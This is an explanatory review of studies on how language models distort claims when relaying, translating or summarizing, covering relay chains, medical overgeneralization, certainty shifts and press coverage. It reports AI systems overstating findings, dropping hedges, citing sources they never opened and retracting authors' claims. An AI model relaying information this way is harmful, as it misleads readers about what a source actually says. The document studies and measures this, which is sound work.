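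That repetition is harmless, but another of their examples contains a lasting error. GPT-4o-mini correctly translated "Elizabeth reads" into the French present tense, "lit", but then translated it back as "Elizabeth read". The next French version was also in the past tense, and the present tense doesn't reappear in any published round. In a scientific claim, the same mistake would turn "the drug works" into "the drug worked".

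A low temperature doesn't protect everything either, since Belem and colleagues found that always choosing the likeliest word increased certainty distortion.

Stricter prompts also reduced the loss. Mohamed and colleagues compared three prompts: a one-line request to translate, their usual prompt, which asked the model to preserve the meaning, and a longer one that also told it not to add, omit or modify any details. The stricter the prompt, the more facts survived. Zeng tested five message formats and got the best results by asking the model to convey every fact and copy names and numbers exactly. After six relays, a strong model still had all the facts and a very small one had 82%. Neither test counted hedges separately, so we don't know whether such prompts would preserve words like "may" as reliably as names.

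### Chains that settle on a style

Repeated rewriting can also change a text's style. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran English-only chains of 50 steps with six models. They told the models to rephrase a text, take inspiration from it or continue it. At each step, programs measured the text's rudeness, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

The 20 starting texts were very different, but the chains tended to move towards similar end states, which the researchers call attractors. Rude texts became polite very quickly. GPT-3.5 made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o-mini made them longer. A text's difficulty could stay the same after one rewrite but change dramatically over many, so testing a single rewrite would not have revealed the change.

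To find an attractor, the researchers fitted a straight line that predicts a property's value at the end of a chain from its value at the start: end = I + s × start. If s is between −1 and 1, running chain after chain moves the value towards the attractor, I / (1 − s). Suppose I is 30 and s is 0.5 for a text's length in words, so that the length approaches 60. A text of 100 words would have 80 words after the first chain, 70 after the second and 65 after the third, while a text of 20 words would have 40, 50 and 55.

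The strength of an attractor is 1 − s, so it is 0.5 in this example. Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every combination of model, task and property, but this definition counts even a very weak pull, so the strengths are more informative. Rephrasing, the task most like translation, had the weakest attractors, and continuing a text had the strongest. A chain of faithful translations should therefore keep more of a speaker's tone than a chain of free rewrites.

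### Why a small bias adds up

Attractors arise because a model's changes tend to go in one direction, which matters even when each change is tiny. In an invented example, a program scores how alarming a report sounds from 0 to 100, and the original scores 50. Each relay moves the score three points up or down at random, then adds one point because the models are slightly more likely to choose dramatic words.

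| Relays | Total from the bias | Typical total from random changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 25 | 25 | 15 |

Over four relays, the random changes usually cancel in part, because some go up and others go down. They would add up to 12 points only if they all went the same way. Their typical total (the standard deviation) grows with the square root of the number of relays, so it is twice as large after four relays as after one. The bias never cancels, so it grows in proportion to the number of relays.

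In one story with four relays, random changes matter more than the bias. Across 100 such stories, the random changes nearly average out, leaving a typical error of 0.6 points in the average, while the bias is still four points. A bias too small to notice in any single article can therefore change the tone of the news as a whole.

Factual errors rarely cancel. A later translation can make an overly alarming text calmer, but it is very unlikely to change "bus" back to "lorry driver" by chance. Facts therefore disappear even without a bias. If each translation had a 98% chance of preserving a fact, the fact would have a 92% chance of surviving four translations but only a 2% chance of surviving 200 (100 two-way rounds).

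### What newer models do

Nobody appears to have repeated the 100-round experiment with the leading models of 2026, but related tests suggest that the collapse isn't inevitable. In Zeng's six-relay chains, a strong commercial model preserved at least 97% of the facts in every format, while a model with 1.5 billion parameters preserved 61% to 82%. The texts were short, and the models had to pass on everything.

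Longer and harder tasks still cause serious losses. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, had 19 models edit documents and then reverse each edit, for example by splitting an organization's accounts into categories and merging them again. After 20 edits, three leading models of early 2026 had lost or corrupted about 25% of the content on average. Around 80% of the damage across the models came from occasional large failures. The steady 98% in the calculation above is therefore too simple, because a chain may preserve the content for several steps and then lose a lot at once.

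Models that scored well after a short chain of edits sometimes scored much worse after a long one. GPT 5 fell from 91.5 after two edits to 48.3 after 20, and Kimi K2.5 fell from 91.1 to 64.1.

The instruction can matter as much as the model. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) asked Gemini 3 Flash, which did so well at translation, to share "the important parts" of an invented news article with the next AI agent. The 195-word article, about a city renovating its libraries, contained 26 details. After 100 steps, an average of 8.8 remained, and most of the loss had occurred in the first 20 steps. The name of the city always survived, but quotations, percentages and hedges usually disappeared. Half of the hedges were lost in the first step.

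The article had only two hedges and one place name, so the exact rates may not apply to other stories. But they suggest that summaries in a news chain are more likely to drop a hedge than translations are. Readers may not notice the loss, since people in the same study rated relayed texts as more credible and polished than the originals, even though they remembered fewer facts from them.

### Shorter chains and editors

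News stories rarely go through 200 translations. The Saint-Denis claim went through only four relays, so the first few steps of these experiments are the most relevant. Within those steps, a good model translating between French and English should lose few facts, but a small model translating through Thai can change some, as the lorry example shows. A single request for "the important parts" can also lead a model to drop a hedge.

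An editor can also return to the original, which the models in these chains could not do. Reading only the latest version is much less useful. Zeng replaced a person's name with a wrong one after the third relay, and three relays later the wrong name remained in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format. Nothing in the message showed that the name was wrong, so a careful model copied it. Having the original helps only if somebody checks it, as the Poilievre case showed.

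Journalists also use several sources, which could help them catch an error. *When Generated Information Returns* (Liu, 2026) tested a version of this with four models that wrote articles from a mixture of true and false accounts. In one condition, each model also received articles from the previous round, and in the other it received more outside accounts instead. By the last round, 92 of 96 articles contained the complete false claim when the models received earlier articles, compared with 85 when they didn't. However, fewer articles endorsed the claim when the models received earlier articles (14, compared with 22).

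One of the false claims placed a NASA briefing in Houston instead of Washington. The models often wrote that most community posts placed the event in Houston. This was true of the posts they had received, but it passed the wrong city on to the next writer. False accounts outnumbered correct ones by three to one throughout, so the experiment can't show how often a normal mix of sources would correct an error. It shows why an editor who finds "Houston" in five articles should check whether they all relied on the same source.

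## Research summaries that claim more than the study

In one medical abstract, researchers reported that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. They specified the two weekly doses tested and reported that the drug had no effect on body mass index. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B summarized the result as "dulaglutide is an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients. The summary has the right drug, disease and age group but omits the doses, the placebo and the 26-week period.

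This is overgeneralization, restating a finding with a wider scope than the source gave it, and it can happen in a single retelling. The dulaglutide sentence comes from one of 4,900 summaries that Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected from ten models for *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*. They concluded that six of the ten models tended to broaden the claims they summarized.

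### Three ways to broaden a finding

Peters and Chin-Yee took 100 abstracts from four leading medical journals, including *The Lancet*, and 100 from journals that cover many sciences, such as *Nature*. The models wrote 4,300 summaries of these abstracts and 600 summaries of full medical articles. Two coders looked for three kinds of broad claim in the originals and the summaries.

A generic is a statement about a whole category of people or things, with no "some", "most" or number to limit it. One abstract reported that among people who had a hip or knee replaced because of osteoarthritis, aspirin led to more blood clots within 90 days than the drug enoxaparin did. In LLaMA 3.3's summary, enoxaparin "is more effective than aspirin" at preventing clots after these operations. The summary left out the 90-day period and the fact that the patients had osteoarthritis.

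A change from past to present tense can also broaden a claim. In another study, drinking coffee "did not result in significantly more" early heartbeats of a certain type than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. The present tense extends the result from the study's participants to coffee drinkers in general.

Models also turned descriptions into recommendations. A heart disease study described its results as "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet" for people who already had the disease. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summary, the diet "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach". The original was already close to advice, but "preferred" ranks this diet above the alternatives.

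The three kinds overlap, because a generic is always in the present tense. Some are also much more common than others. When GPT-4 Turbo summarized all 200 abstracts, it introduced a generic in 51 summaries and a recommendation in five.

A third coder, who didn't know where the texts came from, checked 100 of them and agreed closely with the others (0.79 to 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Verb tense is much easier to judge than expressed certainty, on which raters in Wührl and colleagues' study agreed only weakly.

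### Where the 73% comes from

Twenty of the 100 medical abstracts already contained a broad claim. The table shows how many of each model's 100 summaries contained a broad claim under three prompts. The plain prompt only asked for a summary. The step-by-step prompt included the phrase "take a deep breath", which had improved accuracy in an earlier study. The accuracy prompt told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies. A dash means Peters and Chin-Yee didn't test that combination.

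| Model | Plain | Step by step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – | – |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |

The study's best-known figure, 73%, comes from one cell of this table. With the accuracy prompt, LLaMA 3.3 made broad claims in 93 summaries, 73 more than the number of abstracts that made them. With the plain prompt, the average increase across the ten models was about 27 summaries.

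The 73% figure understates LLaMA 3.3's problem in one way. Only 80 abstracts lacked a broad claim, and the model added one to 73 of them, or about 91%.

The high rates also apply only to medicine. In the journals covering many sciences, 88 of the 100 abstracts already contained a broad claim, so there were few left for the models to broaden. When GPT-4 Turbo summarized the medical abstracts, the number with a broad claim rose by 30, but for the other abstracts it rose by only three.

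Some of the paper's other figures are easy to misread because they are odds ratios. The odds of a broad claim are the number of texts with one divided by the number without. The odds are 20 divided by 80, or 0.25, for the medical abstracts and 89 divided by 11, or about 8, for LLaMA 3.3's plain summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee's statistical model, which also accounts for other factors, gives a ratio of 39 between the two. They describe such summaries as 39 times more likely to contain a broad claim, but the share of summaries with one was 89%, about four and a half times the 20% for abstracts.

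The line between good and bad models is less clear than Peters and Chin-Yee suggest. They recommend Claude because its summaries didn't differ significantly from the originals, and they list ChatGPT-4.5 among the six models whose summaries did. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 40 summaries with broad claims and ChatGPT-4.5 had 41. Their p-values, which measure how easily chance could produce differences from the originals at least that large, were 0.064 and 0.047, on either side of the usual cutoff of 0.05. Peters and Chin-Yee set a stricter cutoff of 0.025 for this analysis, and ChatGPT-4.5 doesn't meet it, which leaves five models that broadened claims significantly.

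### Prompts and temperature

The accuracy prompt nearly doubled the odds of a broad claim compared with the plain prompt. The number of DeepSeek summaries with broad claims rose from 46 to 87, while the number for Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 31 to 24.

Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to telling somebody not to think of a pink elephant, but they haven't tested that explanation. The prompt may also have been too vague, since a request to avoid inaccuracies doesn't specify that changing "was" to "is" counts as one. That could explain why the prompt didn't help, but not why it made most models worse. They tested only one wording, so a more specific prompt might still work.

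Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 reduced the odds of a broad claim by 76%. For example, if 60% of summaries contained a broad claim at 0.7, about 26% would at 0. Most people can't do this because chatbot websites often don't let them change the temperature. Lowering it may also increase certainty distortion, as Belem and colleagues found.

### Comparison with expert summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the 100 full articles with summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, which medical experts write for other clinicians. The experts' summaries didn't contain significantly more broad claims than the articles. The odds of a broad claim were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

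The 4.85 figure is also an odds ratio. If half of the expert summaries had contained a broad claim, it would mean that 83% of the models' summaries did, which is 1.7 times as many.

The figure combines models with very different results. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 400 of the 600 summaries, and ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek wrote 100 each. The ratio was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo in one of its four rounds and about 29 for DeepSeek. The figure excludes Claude and LLaMA, the models with the lowest and highest rates on abstracts.

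The experts were also an unusually careful comparison group. The university press officers studied by Sumner and colleagues would probably have done worse than the *Journal Watch* writers. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge this. Their result shows that these models were less careful than specialists writing for doctors, but not necessarily less careful than the people who usually tell the public about research.

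### How the press reported the study

In an article for Stuff (2025), the two researchers themselves put the rate of overgeneralization "as high as 73 per cent for some models". The words "for some models" keep the main qualification, although only one model reached 73%.

Utrecht University's press office reported in *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* that large language models produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases, without mentioning that the figure describes one model's response to one prompt. Despite the "up to", readers who don't know this will probably take 73% as a general error rate. "Inaccurate" is also stronger than the study supports, because Peters and Chin-Yee compared the summaries with the originals and deliberately didn't judge whether the broader claims were true. Healthcare in Europe's *Generative AI routinely blows up science findings*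 repeated the 73% in almost the same words and changed "most leading chatbots" to "generative AI" in the headline.

Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* also broadened the study's comparison with experts. It reported that ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than human experts to oversimplify, "in an analysis of 4,900 summaries". The comparison used 600 summaries, none of them by Llama.

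Times Higher Education's *AI research summaries ‘exaggerate findings’, study warns* (2025) called the newest bots "the worst offenders", but the newest model in the study, ChatGPT-4.5, made fewer broad claims than ChatGPT-4o or GPT-4 Turbo.

These changes are small, and each article gets the main point right. But they are the same kind of change that Peters and Chin-Yee counted in the models' summaries, and a university and several news outlets published them.

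### Whether a broader claim is a mistake

A present-tense generalization can be true. Few doctors would object to the generic statement "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events." Peters and Chin-Yee accept that science depends on such statements and that readers want to know what a result means for them now.

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch argues that the study measures faithfulness to the text and can't separate exaggeration from reasonable inference. He points out that researchers write abstracts to be brief and defensible, then interpret their results much more freely in the discussion section, and that readers expect a summary to include some of that interpretation. If he is right, a summary that goes beyond the wording of the abstract may be appropriate.

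Some of the study's examples support him. In one abstract, weight-loss surgery "was associated" with fewer cancers among adults with obesity. DeepSeek changed this to "is associated." The study counted the change as an overgeneralization, as it did the dulaglutide sentence, although DeepSeek still specified adults with obesity and didn't present the association as causal.

One good reply to Grawitch is that Peters and Chin-Yee used full articles as well as abstracts. They compared 600 summaries with the full articles, where the researchers had room to interpret their results, and the odds of a broad claim were 6.7 times as high in the summaries.

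In a study of a procedure for patients whose poor circulation threatened a limb, the researchers wrote that it "was safe and could be performed successfully". DeepSeek's summary began "The study concluded that" and called the procedure "a safe and effective treatment option". But surgeons can perform a procedure successfully without it helping the patient. Even if later trials show that this one is effective, the summary attributes a conclusion to the researchers that they didn't draw. A model could present other evidence of effectiveness separately, with its own source.

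The wording of a conclusion affects how widely readers think it applies. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 research conclusions to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees. Each conclusion appeared as a generic, in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated how widely it applied on a five-point scale, from only the people studied to all people. Ratings were 0.36 points lower for the past tense than for the generic, and 0.30 points lower for the hedged version.

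These differences are modest, but ratings also varied by reader. Psychologists rated the generics about 0.3 points lower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers rated them about 0.5 points lower. A scientist who writes "the treatment is effective" may therefore expect a narrower reading than the public will give it.

Peters and colleagues also asked which wording would best report a single statistically significant result. Of the human participants, 64% chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and 6% chose "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the second wording 52% of the time, and one of its explanations was that hedging "can dilute the message". DeepSeek-V3.1 mostly chose "suggests", as people did. A model's survey answers may not match what it writes in a summary, but ChatGPT-5's preference is consistent with the tendency Peters and Chin-Yee found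 in older models.

### What an abstract leaves out

The abstract isn't always the most cautious part of a paper, though Grawitch's argument assumes it is. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, read articles from eight journals. The model identified each article's main result and rated, from one to ten, how strongly it was claimed in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions. About 14,000 articles had ratings for all three sections.

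In six of the eight journals, the average claim was weakest in the discussion. In the other two, the humanities and social science journals, claims were similarly strong in all three sections. A model given only the abstract will therefore often get a more confident version of the result than one given the discussion.

The evidence for this is limited. All eight journals belong to one publisher, MDPI, and no person checked the ratings. Thelwall argues that checking was unnecessary because he wanted to measure how strong the claims look to a model, but another model might rate them differently. The experiment also didn't include any summaries. GPT-OSS was given each article in full, so nobody yet knows how much more confident its summary would be if it were given only the abstract.

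A paper's abstract can leave out the limits of a finding before any model summarizes it. Peters and Chin-Yee's abstract reports that model summaries were "nearly five times more likely" to contain broad generalizations than "human-authored science summaries", but it doesn't mention that the humans were medical experts writing for clinicians, or which models the study tested. A model given only the abstract couldn't restore those facts. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026), which studies summaries that overstate their sources, also omits them when it cites the result.

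Abstracts of AI research often claim more than the study showed. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, estimated that 52.5% of their abstracts (range 47.3% to 57.9%) drew a conclusion about a whole class of systems from the particular models tested. In its invented example, researchers test GPT-4o mini with a basic prompt and no tools, and conclude in the abstract that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis". A model could summarize that sentence accurately and still mislead readers. The summary would also do well on Peters and Chin-Yee's test, which counts only what the summary adds.

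Models often rely on abstracts because the full article is behind a paywall or there is too much to read. *Trial Files* (Zorcic, Bartsch and colleagues, 2026) describes a newsletter for doctors in which a model summarizes new clinical trials from five leading journals. Doctors need this help because researchers publish more than 100 trials a day, but the model works from the abstracts. A doctor who wants to know which patients the researchers excluded may have to open the article.

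### Newer models

Peters and Chin-Yee concluded that newer models tended to overgeneralize more, but the evidence was thin even at the time. With the plain prompt, the six newer models added an average of 32 broad claims per 100 medical abstracts, compared with 18.5 for the four older ones. Without LLaMA 3.3, the newer models' average falls to about 25. DeepSeek and ChatGPT-4.5 both added fewer than GPT-4 Turbo or LLaMA 2. The researchers also collected most of the newer models' summaries through chatbot websites, whereas the older models' figures in the table come from a programming interface with a fixed temperature.

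They suggest training could be the cause, because people who rate a model's answers may prefer those that sound confident and widely useful. This is plausible, but a comparison of ten models with different makers and settings can't establish it.

Nobody appears to have repeated the test with the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. Grawitch used the study's three prompts to have ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarize the study's own paper. He didn't reliably get the same kinds of generalization, but he calls this anecdotal. Other studies from 2026 have tested fairly recent models on related tasks.

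Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarize 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers. The prompts told the models to use only the trial record, and the temperature was 0. A single annotator rated 51 of the summaries on six aspects of faithfulness, from one (a clear violation) to three (fully faithful). The average was lowest for unsupported claims, at 1.55, so the models went beyond the record despite the instruction and the low temperature. Some of the additions may have been true background knowledge, which would still have lowered the score.

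Models can err in opposite directions. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models assessed research papers about microbes and cancer. When their ratings differed from the experts', two Gemini 2.5 models tended to rate the evidence slightly stronger, and GPT-5 slightly weaker.

In the most recent test, from October 2026, Singha Roy and colleagues studied agents that search for sources and write a long report with citations, which is harder than summarizing one abstract. A program extracted the main conclusions from each report and searched the cited documents twice, once for evidence that supported a conclusion and once for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A model judge scored each conclusion from one (faithful to the evidence) to five. For one of the study's four sets of questions, the table gives the percentage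 of conclusions that scored at least three, which the researchers regard as materially misleading, and at least four, which they call severe.

| System | Three or more | Four or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 27.4 | 2.3 |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 28.9 | 3.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.5 | 3.6 |
| QUEST | 55.2 | 11.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.5 | 6.2 |
| DR Tulu | 61.3 | 7.1 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4 | 35.3 |

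The ranking is more reliable than the percentages. When two people scored 73 of the conclusions, they gave the same score only 58% of the time. One of them agreed with about 62% of the judge's scores of three or more, so the true rates may be considerably lower. Even so, Claude's good record with abstracts doesn't guarantee one with research reports.

Some of the overstatements were familiar, such as applying a result beyond the conditions of the experiment. Others can arise only when a model combines sources. One report recommended three techniques for making AI models cheaper to run and claimed that together they would keep a very large model fast. Each had reduced costs in some setting, but none of the cited documents described a test of all three together. Someone checking each citation separately would have found support for every part of the claim except the conclusion about their combined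 effect.

The agents often cited documents they hadn't opened. On the same questions, Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Luna worked mostly from search excerpts with a median length of 585 characters, shorter than a typical abstract.

Singha Roy and colleagues therefore gave each model the full text of the documents it had cited, instructions to match its claims to the evidence, or both. The table shows the percentage of conclusions that still scored three or more.

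| What the model had | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29 | 61 |
| Web search and instructions | 26 | 44 |
| Full documents | 23 | 51 |
| Full documents and instructions | 12 | 25 |

The two changes had a larger effect together than either had alone, because a model can only mention a limit that is in the text it is given, and even then it may leave the limit out. The improved reports were 1.3 to 1.4 times as long as the originals, so some of the gain in accuracy required extra length, and people usually ask for a summary because they want something short.

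## Rewriting that changes how certain a claim sounds

In one scientific paper, researchers wrote that people's happiness about having a child "may be strongest when the event is first experienced". Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite paraphrased this as "is strongest during the first experience". The paraphrase removes the doubt but applies to the same people as the original, so a check for overgeneralization would miss the change.

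Belem and colleagues measured how often language models change the certainty a sentence expresses when they rewrite it. On average across four tasks, the five models they compared changed it in 30% to 49% of rewrites. The rate reached 75% in news-style rewrites.

### Counting stronger and weaker rewrites

Let c(x) be how certain a text x sounds, from 0 to 1. A rewrite changes this by δ = c(rewrite) − c(original). Certainty distortion is the share of rewrites in which δ isn't zero. Its upward part is the share that sound more certain than the original (δ > 0), and its downward part is the share that sound less certain (δ < 0).

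These ten rewrites are invented.

| Original | Rewrite | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| The drug may reduce pain. | The drug reduces pain. | Up |
| Coffee appears to delay sleep. | Coffee seems to delay sleep. | Same |
| The dam probably failed at night. | The dam failed at night. | Up |
| The results suggest that bees avoid the crop. | The results show that bees avoid the crop. | Up |
| Sleep loss impairs memory. | Sleep loss may impair memory. | Down |
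| The fossil is 70 million years old. | The fossil dates from 70 million years ago. | Same |
| The virus could spread by air. | The virus might spread by air. | Same |
| We found that the lake is shrinking. | Researchers found that the lake is shrinking. | Same |
| Tests prove that the bridge is safe. | Tests suggest that the bridge is safe. | Down |
| The tremor possibly caused the landslide. | The tremor probably caused the landslide. | Up |

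The model made the claim sound more certain in four of the ten rewrites and less certain in two. The upward part of certainty distortion is therefore 40%, the downward part is 20%, and the total is 60%.

The measure ignores the size of a change, so "possibly" becoming "probably" counts as much as a hedge disappearing.

### A model as the judge of certainty

Belem and colleagues used 397 single-sentence findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports at a Boston hospital. They picked half of the radiology sentences for sounding uncertain and half for sounding certain. The models paraphrased every sentence. They also rewrote the scientific findings as a *New York Times* journalist would, and the radiology sentences in plain language.

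The model judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. The original and the rewrite were labelled only "Text A" and "Text B", and the judge chose one of five answers from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". Models can favour whichever text comes first, so the judge compared each pair twice, once in each order. If the two answers picked different texts, the researchers counted the pair as unchanged.

To check the judge, they had 129 people with university degrees compare 240 of the pairs. The people agreed with each other only weakly (about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement). The judge's answers correlated with the average human answer at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical participant. The judge therefore predicts the average human answer better than one person does, but it can easily be wrong about a particular sentence.

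Participants also had to pass a screening test by choosing the majority's answer for at least four of five examples. As in the study by Terranova and colleagues, this may have excluded people who interpret hedges in unusual ways.

In an earlier trial of the judge, the researchers had other models edit scientific findings to make them more certain, less certain or equally certain. The judge then compared 100 edited sentences of each kind with their originals. It correctly identified 99 of the weaker versions and 91 of the stronger ones. But it also reported a change in 13 of the 100 sentences that were supposed to be equally certain, and rated nine of those 13 as more certain than the original. The final judge used a different prompt, so its error rate may differ. If it is similar, some of the lowest rates in the study could be mostly noise.

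### Which rewrites changed most

The table gives the percentage of rewrites whose certainty changed.

| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, plain language | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 37.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 43.0 |
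| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 49.4 |

Most of these changes were slight. When the researchers counted only the pairs the judge rated "Clearly", the rates for news-style rewrites fell to between 4.3% and 15.6%. Four of the five models still had more upward changes than downward ones.

Radiology sentences changed less than scientific findings did. Belem and colleagues suggest this is because a model was trained on many general claims about topics such as sleep or exercise and may fall back on their familiar wording, but has no information about a particular patient's lungs. A simpler possible explanation is that the prompts differed. The prompt for scientific paraphrases included an instruction to avoid copying phrases from the original, which pushes the model to replace "may" along with everything else. The prompt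 for radiology paraphrases had no such instruction, and the one for plain-language versions included an instruction to preserve all clinical information.

Shortening explains part of the effect, because dropping a hedge is an easy way to save words. Shorter rewrites were more likely to sound more certain. But even among rewrites within one word of the original's length, several models made around half of the news-style sentences sound more certain.

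The rates were lower for longer texts. When the models paraphrased or summarized 500 whole abstracts, 15% to 25% of the claims changed in certainty, and claims became more certain 3 to 11 times as often as they became less certain. For whole radiology reports, 2% to 5% of sentences changed in certainty. Nobody has compared the judge's ratings with people's ratings on these longer texts. The prompts for abstracts also included an instruction to keep an academic tone.

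### Comparison with journalists

The 397 findings came with sentences journalists had written about them. Belem and colleagues ran the judge on these too, and 23.9% differed from the paper in certainty, about half the rate for the best of the five models when writing in news style. This is a better benchmark for the models than the 60% that Wührl and colleagues found for human reporting, because the same judge scored the journalists' sentences and the models'.

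Belem and colleagues warn that the comparison with journalists isn't controlled. The journalists may have had more information than the one sentence, and they were writing for a publication rather than following a prompt.

The selection of sentences probably also favoured the journalists. The researchers kept only findings whose news version scored high for matching the paper's content, which may have excluded news sentences that badly distorted a finding. The models' rewrites went through no such filter. A fair test would give journalists and models the same sentences and the same instructions.

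### Models that weaken claims

Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3 8B strengthened claims 1.5 to 2 times as often as they weakened them in both science and radiology. Llama 3.3 was balanced in science and mostly weakened claims in radiology. GPT-5.4 nano was close to balanced in science but strengthened claims three times as often as it weakened them in radiology.

Larger versions of three of these models show no consistent tendency either. The table gives the percentages of news-style rewrites that sounded more certain and less certain than the original.

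| Model | Stronger | Weaker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2 | 21.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.1 | 24.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 31.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6 | 25.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1 | 26.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7 | 24.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6 | 26.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9 | 19.6 |

GPT-5.4 weakened claims twice as often as it strengthened them. But in radiology paraphrases, it strengthened 16.2% of claims and weakened only 2.8%. Within the Claude family, the larger models strengthened fewer claims than the smaller ones but weakened about as many.

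The judge is a GPT-5.4 model, so it might have been biased towards wording from GPT-5.4 models. The researchers therefore repeated the test with a scoring program from 2024, and GPT-5.4 mini again weakened news-style claims more often than it strengthened them.

In one rewrite, GPT-5.4 nano weakened a claim by adding a second hedge. In the original, the findings "suggest the value" of chicken eggs for testing cancer drugs. In the rewrite, they suggest that the eggs "may provide" a valuable platform. Claude Haiku 4.5 weakened another part of the same sentence when it replaced a claim of "remarkable" efficacy for a drug delivery system with "shows promise".

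Random changes alone tend to strengthen hedged sentences and weaken firm ones. To allow for this, Belem and colleagues ranked the scientific findings by certainty and compared the bottom quarter with the top quarter. All the models except GPT-5.4 nano strengthened 50% to 75% of the least certain findings but weakened only 20% to 50% of the most certain ones, so their tilt towards certainty is more than random change.

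### Retreating from claims before a reviewer objects

Asking a model to check a text can shift its rewrite much further towards doubt. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers so that they would hold up under peer review. All the papers appeared before ChatGPT, so they were written without its help. Each model saw only the paragraph and a note about where it came from.

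GPT-6 Astra softened 38% of the authors' claims by weakening them or limiting them to the conditions tested. It retracted another 7.9%, either denying the claim or writing that the authors hadn't shown it. No other model retracted more than 1%. Claude Opus 5.5 softened 12% and retracted 0.4%.

Liao and colleagues also had some models criticize a paragraph and then revise it based on their own criticism. After one round, GPT-6 Astra had retracted 25% of the claims, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 5.5. In one case, a model replaced a paper's statement that a network "has better stability properties" with a statement that the authors did not claim this.

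Some of these changes were warranted. Two PhD students read the full papers and examined 58 claims from revisions that GPT-6 Astra made when asked to address a reviewer's likely concerns. They agreed that the model had changed 48 of the claims, and that 28 of the changes were warranted and 10 were unnecessary. Both students considered 20 of the changed claims overstated or contradicted by the results, and all 20 of those changes were warranted.

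Both students considered only four of the changed claims fully supported, and all four changes were unnecessary, though none was an outright retraction. The sample consisted mostly of claims that a program had marked as retracted, so it can't show how often the model weakens a sound claim in ordinary use.

The model also added new qualifications. The students checked 60 of these, from three models, and agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 were warranted and three were wrong. Even redundant qualifications affected readers. Four other PhD students rated how certain the authors seemed, on a five-point scale. The average was 4.35 for paragraphs that GPT-6 Astra had only polished and 3.38 for those it had revised to satisfy a reviewer. The difference is large, but it comes from a very small group of readers.

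AI reviewers preferred the cautious versions. When another model deleted only the qualifications, the reviewers' overall scores fell by 0.82 points out of 10.

An author who asks for this kind of help can reject a change she disagrees with. But when an AI translates or summarizes a speaker's claim for other people, the speaker usually never sees the new version, so retracting the claim for her would misrepresent her even if the retraction were warranted.

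### Repeated paraphrasing of radiology sentences

Belem and colleagues also had each model paraphrase its own output, up to five times in all, and compared every version with the original. The scientific findings changed mostly in the first paraphrase and little after that. In radiology, the share of strengthened sentences kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had strengthened 20% of the sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. The share of weakened sentences stayed roughly level for every model.

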